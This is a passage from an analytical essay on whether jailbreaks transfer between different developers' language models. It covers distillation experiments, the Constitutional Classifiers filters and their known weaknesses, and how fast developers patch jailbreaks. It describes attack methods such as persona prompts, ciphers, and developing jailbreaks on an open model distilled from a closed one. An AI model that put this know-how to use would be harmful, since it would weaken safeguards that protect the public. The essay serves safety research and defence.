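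Later papers report more than one refusal direction. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes regions of directions, with up to five dimensions, that control refusal in versions of Gemma, Qwen and Llama. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals on safety grounds and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each kind had its own direction, but pushing a model along any of them had much the same effect, apparently because the directions have a common core.

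The refusal direction's role in producing refusals may also vary more between model families than the original study suggested. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a study of models that can use software tools, erasing the direction made Command-R refuse harmful prompts less often and had a similar but weaker effect in Mistral and Llama. It made refusals more common in Qwen and Gemma. Arditi and colleagues had found the opposite in earlier Qwen and Gemma models, so either newer versions work differently or the result depends on how researchers extract the direction. A weaker signal along the direction still predicted unsafe tool use in every model, with a score of 0.76 to 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

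### The same method with different data

The ideal test of whether a shared training method leaves the same gaps despite different safety data would be to train copies of one base model with that method on different safety examples, then compare which jailbreaks work. The appendix to *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that refusals vary widely among officially released chat models, and that one Mistral model complied with about 70% of clearly harmful requests. But without the developers' safety data, nobody can tell which differences come from that data, so comparing released models can't replace the experiment.

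*Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares models before and after a known change to their safety training. Training on adversarial examples reduced the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from 11.5% to 2.1–3.1% in an 8-billion-parameter model, and from 20.1% to about 1% in a 3-billion-parameter model. It also made the larger model refuse more harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, raising the refusal rate from 20–22% to 74–84%. Companies that use the same method can therefore end up with very different refusal rates, depending on their data and on how many needless refusals they accept. These rates don't show whether the same jailbreaks still work on both models.

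In part of their experiment, Chang and colleagues also took three base models pretrained on the same text with different seeds and replaced the safety examples from the Tülu 3 recipe with an equal number from other public collections. The extra correlation from sharing a base model barely changed, from 0.175 with the original examples to 0.178 with the replacements.

The effect of sharing a base model therefore doesn't depend on one particular safety dataset. But both numbers come from comparing models trained on the same safety examples. A direct test would train two copies of one base model on different safety examples and compare their weaknesses. If the correlation stayed near 0.98, as it is for copies with the same safety data, the choice of examples would hardly matter. If the correlation fell to 0.5, private safety data would be a strong reason to expect companies' weaknesses to differ.

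### Ordinary and unusual inputs

The main weakness of premise 3 is that jailbreaks are often unusual inputs, and models that agree on ordinary inputs may disagree on unusual ones. Training determines what a model does with text like its training data, but leaves it much freer elsewhere. The same thing happens with simple curves. The functions

$$f(x) = x \qquad\text{and}\qquad g(x) = x + x(x-1)(x-2)(x-3)$$

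are equal at 0, 1, 2 and 3. At 5, $f$ is 5 and $g$ is 125. Someone who tested them only at the first four points would conclude that they were the same function.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes an experiment with five language models pretrained on the same text with different random seeds. The researchers fine-tuned each model 20 times. Although the training procedure was identical, the resulting models differed substantially in how much they relied on particular shortcuts. A standard test doesn't reveal such differences if the shortcuts usually give the right answer.

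Results from image classifiers are weaker evidence about jailbreaks than they first appear. An adversarial photo is almost identical to a normal one and exploits features that were useful for classifying normal photos, so there is good reason to expect separately trained classifiers to react alike. A jailbreak may not resemble anything in either company's training data, so this explanation may not apply to it.

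Language models pretrained on the same data can still differ in which jailbreaks work best on them. In part of their test, Chang and colleagues used prompts that each placed one of 300 harmful requests in one of 91 jailbreak templates. When two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the same template worked best on both only 27% of the time. That is well above the 1.1% expected from picking a template at random, but far below the 67% for two copies of the same base model.

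The researchers then removed the effects of each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty, leaving only how well particular templates worked with particular requests. The gap in correlation between models that shared a base model and models from separate runs rose from 0.210 to 0.525. Since a correlation can't exceed 1, the correlation for models from separate runs must then have been no more than about 0.48. Much of the overall similarity between models from separate runs therefore came from some templates being strong against every model and some requests being easy to get answered.

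Even an exact repeat of the training did not reproduce a model's particular weaknesses. The team pretrained one model twice more with the same data, in the same order and from the same starting weights, so the two repeats differed only because of tiny variations in how the chips did the arithmetic. The repeats were barely more similar to each other or to the original than models trained with different seeds were. If one laboratory can't recreate the details of its own model's weaknesses, two companies are unlikely to share them because they trained on similar web text.

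A template's general strength is distinct from how well its wording happens to match a particular request, and an attacker who wants to break many models will look for strong templates. If this reading of the results is right, the most powerful jailbreaks should transfer best, and those that depend on an odd match between wording and request should usually fail on other models. Jailbreaks in fluent, ordinary language should also transfer better than nonsense strings, because they are closer to the kind of text on which separately trained models agree.

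## Experiments that make models more alike and then attack them

If similar models fail on the same inputs, making two models more alike should make jailbreaks transfer better between them. Two research teams trained some language models on the outputs of others, and both found that jailbreaks then transferred better. But fine-tuning on any text can change how readily a model refuses requests, and neither team ran the comparison that would separate this side effect from the effect of training on another model's outputs in particular.

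### Similarity and transfer among 20 models

Angell and colleagues began with 20 open-weight chat models as their developers had released them: seven of Meta's Llama 3 models, seven of Google's Gemma models and six of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models. The models had between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. The researchers combined 313 harmful requests with 33 kinds of jailbreak to make 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for a total of about two million answers, and the StrongREJECT judge scored each answer from 0 to 1. A single answer per prompt would have been misleading, because for nearly one prompt in five the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

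To measure similarity, the researchers fed each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its representations about four-fifths of the way through its layers. They found the 100 nearest neighbours of every instruction in each model, then divided the number of neighbour links that two models had in common by the number that appeared in either. If two models share a fraction $s$ of their neighbours, this score is

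$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means that they share two-thirds of their neighbours. Few pairs scored higher than that.

The measure of transfer is less intuitive. It asks how well a prompt's strength on model A, meaning its average score there, predicts whether it breaks model B:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(\text{strength on A of a prompt that breaks B} \;>\; \text{strength on A of a prompt that doesn't}\big)$$

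Suppose four prompts have strengths of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 on A, and the first and third break B. Pairing each prompt that breaks B with each one that doesn't gives four pairs. The prompt that breaks B is stronger on A in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC can be 1 even if only a handful of prompts break B, so it isn't a success rate.

No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so Angell (2026) called the correlation loose in a talk about the work. The correlation was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives just 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

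The correlation could have other causes. Models from the same family scored as more similar than models from different families, and some of them may be distilled from one another or trained on the same data. Of the 190 distinct pairs, 57 are within a family, so the fairest test of transfer between developers would use only the other 133. Ability could also explain part of the correlation. If larger models have more similar representations and can also follow more of the complicated prompts, similarity and transfer will rise together even if neither causes the other.

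The score is based on harmless instructions, so it can't simply reflect which requests the models refuse. This makes a correlation with jailbreaks more impressive. But someone at the talk pointed out that a Llama model before and after refusal training would have almost the same representations of harmless text and completely different refusals. Angell accepted that such counterexamples are possible.

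### Personas and ciphers

Some of the 33 kinds of jailbreak transferred better than others. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona prompts, which give the model a role to play, transferred far more often than ciphers, which disguise the text of the request. It suggests that persona prompts exploit the way models represent ordinary language, which is largely the same across models, whereas ciphers depend on quirks of a particular model.

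This fits the expectation that models agree most on inputs that resemble their training data, but it may have simpler causes. Angell says that persona attacks were the most successful kind, and stronger attacks generally transfer better. A fair test would compare persona prompts and ciphers that are equally strong on the source model. Ciphers can also fail because the target model can't read them. In one of Angell's examples, a model misunderstands a scrambled request and gives harmless advice about a related subject. If this is common, ciphers may transfer better as models get better at decoding them.

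A persona does not guarantee transfer either. One well-known role-play prompt worked extremely well on between three and six of the 20 models and not very well on the rest.

### Training a student on a rival's harmless answers

Angell and colleagues tested whether similarity causes transfer by changing how similar the models were. They paired each of three teacher models with a student from a different family. Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) taught Qwen 2.5 (7 billion), the same Qwen model taught Llama 3.2 (3 billion), and Gemma 2 (27 billion) taught a larger Qwen 2.5 (14 billion).

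Each teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the researchers trained its student to imitate the answers. They never sent the teacher a harmful request. To preserve the student's ability to refuse, they added 5,120 refusals that the student had written before this training, about 9% of the examples. Each student was trained on this data for one pass.

Similarity rose sharply at first and levelled off well before the end. Between the Gemma and Qwen models it rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the neighbours they shared went from about 44 in every 100 to about 59. The other pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Distillation within a family barely changed similarity, perhaps because the models were already about as alike as their sizes allowed.

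The researchers then took the jailbreaks that were strong against each student and tried them on its teacher. Transfer was higher after distillation in all three pairs, whichever cut-off they used to define a strong jailbreak. Angell describes the gains in the two smaller pairs as a little marginal. The gains were larger when the researchers used an automated search to build new attacks against the student. Transfer of those attacks rose by nearly half in one pair and by more in the pair with the largest models.

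An attacker could use this method against a closed model by training an open model on the closed model's harmless answers, developing jailbreaks on that copy, and sending only the finished jailbreaks to the real target. A model that another company had distilled from the target might also serve as the copy. If Chinese developers did train on Claude's outputs, that training could have made their open-weight models more useful for developing attacks on Claude, even if the outputs were all about code.

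That is still a long way from what the experiment tested. The experiment used three pairs of models, one pass through the data and one choice of training settings, and the team built new attacks with only one kind of search. All the models date from 2024, the largest teacher had 27 billion parameters, and there were no external safeguards. The attacks also went only from student to teacher, so the results don't show whether jailbreaks transfer better between two students of the same teacher, which is closer to the situation of two companies that have both distilled Claude.

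### The same neighbours in different coordinates

The finding that similar representations predict which jailbreaks transfer seems at first to conflict with Gupta and colleagues' proof that two networks can share every weakness despite having completely different internal coordinates.

The answer is that Angell and colleagues compare neighbours rather than coordinates. If $a$ and $b$ are one model's representations of two instructions, and a second model's representations are the same vectors rotated by a matrix $Q$, then

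$$\lVert Qa - Qb\rVert^2 = (a-b)^T Q^T Q\,(a-b) = \lVert a-b\rVert^2$$

because $Q^TQ$ is the identity matrix for any rotation. Every distance stays the same, so every instruction keeps its neighbours and the two models get a perfect score of 1. A vector that disables refusals in the first model could still do nothing in the second.

The proof also covers changes of coordinates that affect which neighbours are nearest. Suppose a model represents three instructions as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2). The second is the nearest neighbour of the first. Another model might multiply the first coordinate by 3 and give it a third of the weight when computing its output. Its outputs would be identical, but the nearest neighbour of the first instruction would now be the third. Two models can therefore share all their jailbreaks and still get a low similarity score. This may be one reason some dissimilar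 pairs had strong transfer.

A high neighbourhood similarity score doesn't guarantee transfer either, because a model's output depends on what its later layers do with the representations. The Llama model before and after refusal training is an example. A high score suggests that two models process text in similar ways, but the proof guarantees common weaknesses only if the models also turn their representations into the same outputs.

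### One teacher for a whole group

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used SAR, their count of the distinct attacks needed to break a group, to test what happens when several language models learn from the same teacher.

Their most diverse group had eight open-weight models from Nvidia, IBM, Z.AI, OpenAI and Alibaba. But five of the eight came from the Qwen family, since three were Alibaba's Qwen3 models and Nvidia built its two on Qwen3 base models. A second group had five Qwen models and one Llama model. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, then with versions trained further on answers attributed to Claude.

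For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search with access to the models' predictions looked for added text that would jailbreak as many of the models as possible at once. The table gives the average number of attacks the search needed.

| Models to break | Original models | After R1's answers | After Claude's answers too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight in the diverse group | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
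| Half of the diverse group | 2.04 | 1.49 | 1.40 |
| All six in the Qwen and Llama group | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Half of the Qwen and Llama group | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.01 |

Every number fell at both stages, but in an odd pattern. R1's answers lowered the numbers a lot for the diverse group and only a little for the other group, while Claude's answers did the opposite. Because the Claude stage always came second, it is impossible to tell what effect Claude's answers would have had on their own.

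The team also followed ten small models, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters, as they trained on R1's answers. As with the digit classifiers, the group lost robustness faster than its members did. By the end, SAR at 85% coverage had fallen by 15.0%, while average individual robustness (the share of attacks on single models that fail) had fallen by 5.3%. SAR also fell sooner, after a twentieth of a pass through the data, compared with about a seventh for individual robustness.

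Other search methods gave the same trend, according to the paper, but one of these tests is hard to interpret. It used natural-language attacks on eight models and on versions of them that members of the public had trained on Claude's answers. The plotted results cover 25 requests for the original models and 22 separately selected requests for the retrained versions, so the two sets may not have been equally difficult.

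### What fine-tuning does by itself

Fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals, whoever wrote the text. Angell says that when his team trained students on the teacher's harmless answers without adding any refusals, the students' safety training broke completely. Zhang, Liu and colleagues report in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* that even teaching open models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini compromised the students' safety.

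Weaker refusals can lower SAR even if the models' weaknesses become no more alike. When no set of attacks breaks enough models on a request, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues record the maximum, which is eight attacks in the diverse group. Suppose half of the requests get this maximum because one model withstands every attack on them, and the other half need three attacks each. The average is 5.5. If fine-tuning weakens that model so that only a quarter of the requests get the maximum and the rest need three attacks, the average falls to 4.25. This drop, caused only by weakening one model, is nearly as large as the actual fall from 5.41 to 4.07.

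The same effect could explain part of the gap between 15.0% and 5.3%, because a small change in one resistant model can determine whether a group reaches 85% coverage. It is less likely to explain the fall from 2.04 to 1.49 for half of the diverse group, because an attacker who needs only four of the eight models can ignore the most resistant ones. But those four could all have a Qwen ancestor, so this figure isn't clear evidence about separate developers either.

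The group of six has a more basic problem, because all six original models were base models with no safety training and so had no refusals for a jailbreak to overcome. An attack on such a model might fail because it rambles instead of answering. Training on R1's answers would teach the model to respond like an assistant, and the judge might then label more of its answers as harmful. The fall from 3.26 to 3.07 is therefore almost no evidence about shared weaknesses in safety training.

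Angell and colleagues face the opposite risk, that fine-tuning made the students stricter. Suppose 100 attacks have the same order of strength against a student and its teacher. The 50 strongest break the student and the 20 strongest break the teacher, so 40% of the attacks that work on the student transfer. If fine-tuning makes the student stricter, so that only the 25 strongest attacks still break it, 80% of those transfer. The transfer rate rises because the weaker attacks no longer break the student, even though the order of strength is the same as before for both models.

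There is some evidence that this happened. Before distillation, the well-known role-play prompt scored almost 0.9 on average against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model but hardly worked on its Llama teacher. After the Qwen model learned from Llama's harmless answers, the prompt worked much less well on it. The student may have picked up Llama's caution, or the added refusals may have made it more cautious in general. Asked at the talk whether a different teacher would have had the same effect, Angell said he didn't have enough evidence to tell these explanations apart.

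The team's existing data may partly answer this, because all 20 original models answered the same 10,329 prompts. The researchers could check how well jailbreaks that work on the distilled Qwen model transfer to models other than Llama, its teacher. If transfer to Gemma rose as much as transfer to Llama, distillation probably made the student stricter. If it rose only for Llama, the student must have learned something specific to its teacher.

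### A comparison with different teachers

The experiment on groups needs a control in which every model gets the same amount of fine-tuning but from a different teacher. The teachers also need to be equally good on average, or the comparison will measure which teachers are safer. There is a neat way to arrange this. Take three base models A, B and C and three teachers 1, 2 and 3, and train every combination:

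| | Teacher 1 | Teacher 2 | Teacher 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | A1 | A2 | A3 |
| Model B | B1 | B2 | B3 |
| Model C | C1 | C2 | C3 |

Each column is a group with a common teacher. The same nine models also form three groups whose members all have different teachers: A1, B2 and C3; A2, B3 and C1; and A3, B1 and C2. Since every model appears once in each arrangement, the average individual robustness is the same in both. Any difference in average SAR must come from how the models are grouped.

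With eight base models and eight teachers, this would take 64 training runs. If groups with a common teacher needed 4.1 attacks on average and mixed groups also needed 4.1, fine-tuning alone would account for the fall from 5.4. If the mixed groups still needed 5.4, the common teacher would account for it. An average between 4.1 and 5.4 for the mixed groups seems most likely.

Another approach is to keep the training procedure fixed and vary how vulnerable the teacher is. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) use a design like this in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*. They alter the internal representations of a Llama 2 and a Qwen 2.5 teacher by different amounts to change the teachers' behaviour, then train students only on harmless data. If students of more vulnerable teachers become proportionally more vulnerable, a general side effect of fine-tuning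 can't be the whole explanation.

### Traits hidden in unrelated data

*Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) seems to count against both studies. It found that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait, but mainly to models that started from the same weights.

In one experiment, researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.1 nano to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number, then trained an ordinary copy of the model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The same method passed on harmful tendencies from a model that the researchers had deliberately trained to behave badly. The method didn't work reliably between GPT-4.1 nano and a Qwen model. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, apparently because OpenAI had started both from the same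 weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Suppose a teacher and a student both begin with weights $\theta_0$, and a little training moves the teacher's weights by $d$. For any input, let $J$ be the matrix that gives the effect of a small change in each weight on each output. The teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by approximately $Jd$. One step of training to imitate the teacher, with step size $\eta$, then changes the student's weights by

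$$\Delta = \eta\,J^TJd, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d\cdot\Delta = \eta\,\lVert Jd\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher's change, and usually moves towards it, even if the input is a list of numbers. If the two models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs is no longer $Jd$, and the same weight change may have a quite different effect in the student than in the teacher. The calculation then gives no reason to expect the student to acquire the trait.

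The students in both distillation studies mostly started from different weights than their teachers, so hidden signals of this kind probably don't explain the results. But the students were trained on ordinary answers, and any student can learn the phrasing, caution and way of interpreting a question that are visible in them. Angell compares his experiment to subliminal learning because both use harmless data, but his data was much richer than lists of numbers, which may be why distillation between families worked.

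If so, it matters what kind of answers a developer collects. A company that trains its own base model on a rival model's general conversations could pick up some of that model's weaknesses, while a company that uses only the rival's code might pick up few. Researchers could test this by repeating the distillation between model families with only code. They would also learn how much the alleged distillation of Claude, which mostly concerned technical tasks like coding, matters for jailbreaks.

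The requirement for common starting weights may also have exceptions. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) describes a way to select examples from ordinary preference datasets so that training on them gives a model an unrelated trait, and the same selection worked on models with different architectures. This matters for developers who use the same open preference data, but the researchers deliberately picked examples that would produce the trait, so the result doesn't show that such effects arise by accident. Hidden signals are a more immediate concern for companies that build on the same open-weight release, because their models share starting weights and could pass on traits through data that looks harmless.

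## What keeps developers' weaknesses apart

Premise 4 is that companies' own rules, filters and fixes don't cancel the effect of shared training. In principle, they could cancel it even if two companies' models were identical. Suppose every jailbreak that works on one bare model also works on the other, and each company's filter misses 5% of these jailbreaks. If the filters' misses are independent, a jailbreak that gets past the first filter has a 5% chance of getting past the second, but if both filters miss the same jailbreaks, that chance is 100%. The outcome depends on how good the defences are and whether they fail on different inputs.

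### Different rules, different refusals

The large companies publish quite different rules for their models. OpenAI's Model Spec is long and has many worked examples. It ranks instructions by who gives them, and some of its safety rules apply whatever a customer asks for. Anthropic's new constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour and leaves the model to use judgement, but it also has a short list of absolute prohibitions. Google's public guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and list kinds of output to avoid. All three documents rule out help with building weapons.

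The training methods are more alike. OpenAI and Anthropic both use written principles in training, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 describes training on feedback from people and from other models, called critics.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) measured how differently such models behave. They generated over 300,000 requests, such as one for a persuasive business claim without any caveats, that force a choice between two reasonable values. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered, and another model rated from 0 to 6 how strongly each answer favoured each value. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most models diverged on over 70,000.

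These totals don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to provoke disagreement. Different rules can't fully explain the disagreement. After the researchers removed near-duplicates, there were 43,960 requests on which the twelve models disagreed strongly, and 26,295 on which OpenAI's five models did, though all five are supposed to follow the same Model Spec. When three models judged whether answers complied with the Model Spec, any two of them agreed only about 70% of the time.

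Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) compared refusals more directly in *RefusalBench*. They wrote 47 sets of three protein-design requests. The requests in each set ask for the same work on different proteins: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They sent each request five times to each of 19 models. They also wrote 15 requests with an explicitly harmful purpose, which any well-trained model should refuse. The table gives refusal rates for six of the models.

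| Model | Harmless protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or regulated organism | Explicitly harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

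The first five models come from five companies and differ enormously on the legitimate requests, yet they all refuse nearly every explicitly harmful one. Jailbreaks matter most for requests of that last kind. Differences in policy mostly affect whether an attacker needs a jailbreak at all, and say little about whether the same jailbreak would work on all five models. (DeepSeek V3.2 complied with almost everything, so there was hardly any refusal to overcome.)

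Refusal policy can also change quickly within one company. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 refused almost exactly the same requests. Opus 4.7 refused 23 more, 21 of them about harmless proteins, and accepted none that its predecessors had refused.

Anthropic accused four companies of distilling Claude. In these results, only one of them, Moonshot, had a model that refused about as often as Claude Opus 4.7. The tested models from MiniMax, Alibaba and DeepSeek refused less than 9% of the main requests. If those models did learn from Claude, they mostly didn't learn to refuse what Claude refuses.

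Weidener and colleagues also report that DeepSeek R1 and Claude refuse different requests, with correlations between −0.23 and −0.33. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because R1 clearly refused in only about 2 of roughly 700 answers. The negative correlations therefore probably come from answers that the researchers classed as non-responsive, a category that includes truncated ones.

A model's readiness to refuse seems to be a weak predictor of its resistance to attack. *The Refusal--Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) finds a correlation of −0.03 across 21 models between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones. One model refused 40.7% of the harmless requests but still complied with 11.7% of the harmful ones. With only 21 models, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41.

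Developers' private safety examples could still leave different gaps in different models, as the earlier argument about mismatched generalisation suggests. But plainly worded requests don't reveal those gaps.

### Filters around the model

Some of these refusals came from filters, not from the models. In RefusalBench, a content filter produced all of Claude's refusals of the explicitly harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues attribute the systematic differences between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4 Sonnet on biological topics mainly to a filter Anthropic had placed around Opus.

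*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original version of that filter. It consists of two language models fine-tuned to recognise dangerous content. The input classifier reads the user's prompt. The output classifier estimates, after every token of the model's answer, the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. The output classifier can therefore catch a jailbreak that fooled both the input classifier and the model.

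The training data starts from a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic calls this list a constitution too, but it isn't the one that guides Claude. For chemical weapons, the list permits explaining high-school chemistry and forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes questions and answers for each category. The team then translates and paraphrases them, adds known jailbreaks to them, and has a model invent more attacks. The classifiers also train on harmless text from contractors to learn what to let through.

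Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to ten dangerous questions. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. Nobody got all ten answers with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One report looked successful, but the team traced it to an ordinary software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer. Errors like that are unlikely to recur at another company.

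The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later, more practical version raised the refusal rate on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. In automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the human attackers spent their 3,000 hours on the stricter prototype, not on this version.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless text, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked innocent on its own. The new design therefore checks the question and answer together.

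Judging both with a large classifier is expensive, so the newest version first uses a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the representations that the guarded model computes anyway:

$$p_t = \sigma(w\cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ is the model's representation at token $t$, $w$ and $b$ are numbers fixed by training, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a probability. If the probe's score is high enough, a separate classifier examines the exchange too, and the system combines their scores before the final step into a probability:

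$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Only about 5.5% of real traffic reaches the second stage. The next table compares four versions. A jailbreak counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per million attempts | Relative computing cost | Real requests refused |
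|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The newest system needs much less computing power than the oldest, but it is less certain to be more secure. If it were no more secure, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Nobody in the bounty programme found a jailbreak that got either two-stage system to answer all eight questions. Expert testers outside the programme found such jailbreaks for the version without the probe, but they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

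According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic both use two-stage filters, but OpenAI's first stage checks whether a conversation concerns a sensitive topic such as biology, while Anthropic's checks for signs of a jailbreak. An attacker who wants one prompt to work on both companies' models must get past both kinds of check.

So filters are currently a stronger reason than published rules to expect different weaknesses, but only where companies use them. Anthropic's published tests cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and a strict filter for those topics does not stop jailbreaks for other purposes, such as fraud.

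### One model, several levels of protection

A company can now sell the same model with different filters. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, share an underlying model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Fable 5, the public version, has stricter classifiers for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. When one triggers, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic expected this in less than 5% of sessions. It offered Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards lifted, only to selected organisations.

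The same jailbreak could therefore fail on Fable 5 and work on Mythos 5, although the two have identical weights. A product's resistance to jailbreaks depends on its weights, its filters, the date and sometimes the customer. In August, Anthropic said in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it wanted to give more researchers access to the model's biological abilities through better classifiers and trusted-access programmes.

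The fallback model also complicates testing. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. For a short time, even the question "What is protein?" triggered the switch, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. An apparent jailbreak of Fable 5 may therefore be a jailbreak of Opus 4.8. Something like this apparently happened in Anthropic's own tests of the next version, Fable 5.1. *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, by the blogger paddo (2026), summarises the company's report as saying every successful attack ran on the fallback model.

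The fallback makes it even harder to tell how similar two companies' underlying models are from tests of their finished products. Researchers would have to test the same weights with and without filters.

### Closing a jailbreak after release

Companies also fix jailbreaks after somebody finds them. In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and one other model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* says the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique over 99% of the time.

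Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the fix's classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government lifted the controls after 19 days, but that includes the negotiations, so it doesn't show how long the fix took. Anthropic also opened a bounty programme for new jailbreaks of this kind.

The incident doesn't clearly involve a cross-developer jailbreak. According to Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities when given the prompt. But if a developer never trained its model to refuse such work, the model's compliance isn't a jailbreak.

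In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how well a patch built from very few examples works. They started with one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak and had a language model write about 1,000 imitations of each kind, aimed at different harmful requests. They then fine-tuned a small input classifier on the imitations and on harmless prompts, and set its threshold so that it refused harmless prompts about as often as before.

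New attacks of the same kinds then succeeded 99.6% less often, averaged over models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. Variants that the classifier had never seen, such as the same trick with a different cipher, succeeded 93.6% less often. Filters that searched for telltale patterns of characters did nearly as well on the original attacks but much worse on the variants. A patch can therefore cover more than one wording of an attack if the developer trains it on enough imitations.

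The difference between a 99.6% and a 93.6% reduction in success rate still matters to a patient attacker. If an attack originally worked half the time, the patch would reduce that to 0.2% for the same attack and 3.2% for a variant. Someone who tried 22 variants, each succeeding or failing independently, would have about an even chance of at least one success.

The experiment also didn't let attackers study the new filter and respond. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) reports that two automated attacks, which revise their prompts after every failure, defeated defences that looked strong against fixed prompts. It proposes a defence that keeps learning from the attacks it faces. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) gives some evidence that this is practical. Its developers updated a single filter on ten kinds of attack, one after another, and found that it still recognised the earlier kinds.

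Patching works only if the company controls the running copy. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone who has downloaded them can keep using the old version, even after the company publishes an improved one. Users who run the model on their own computers can also leave out any filter that came with it. Attackers can keep using an old open-weight model to develop new attacks, however often other companies update their closed models.

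### Five developers and one jailbreak

A simple model shows how patching affects a cross-developer jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak works on five developers' products when attackers discover it. The developers patch it independently, each taking 30 days on average, and each one that hasn't yet patched it has the same chance of doing so on any given day.

With five developers at work, the first patch arrives after 30/5 days on average, because any of them could be first. The next takes another 30/4 days, and so on. The average time during which the jailbreak works on at least $k$ products is therefore

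$$30\sum_{j=k}^{5}\frac{1}{j}\ \text{days}$$

This gives 6 days for all five products, 30 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3), or about 24 days, for at least three, and about 69 days for at least one. The table shows how these times change if developers patch more slowly or stop working independently.

| Situation | Works on all five | Works on at least three | Works on at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer takes 30 days on average | 6 days | 24 days | 69 days |
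| Each takes 60 days | 12 days | 47 days | 137 days |
| One takes 180 days, the others 30 | 7 days | 30 days | 192 days |
| Two never patch | 10 days | 55 days | Forever |
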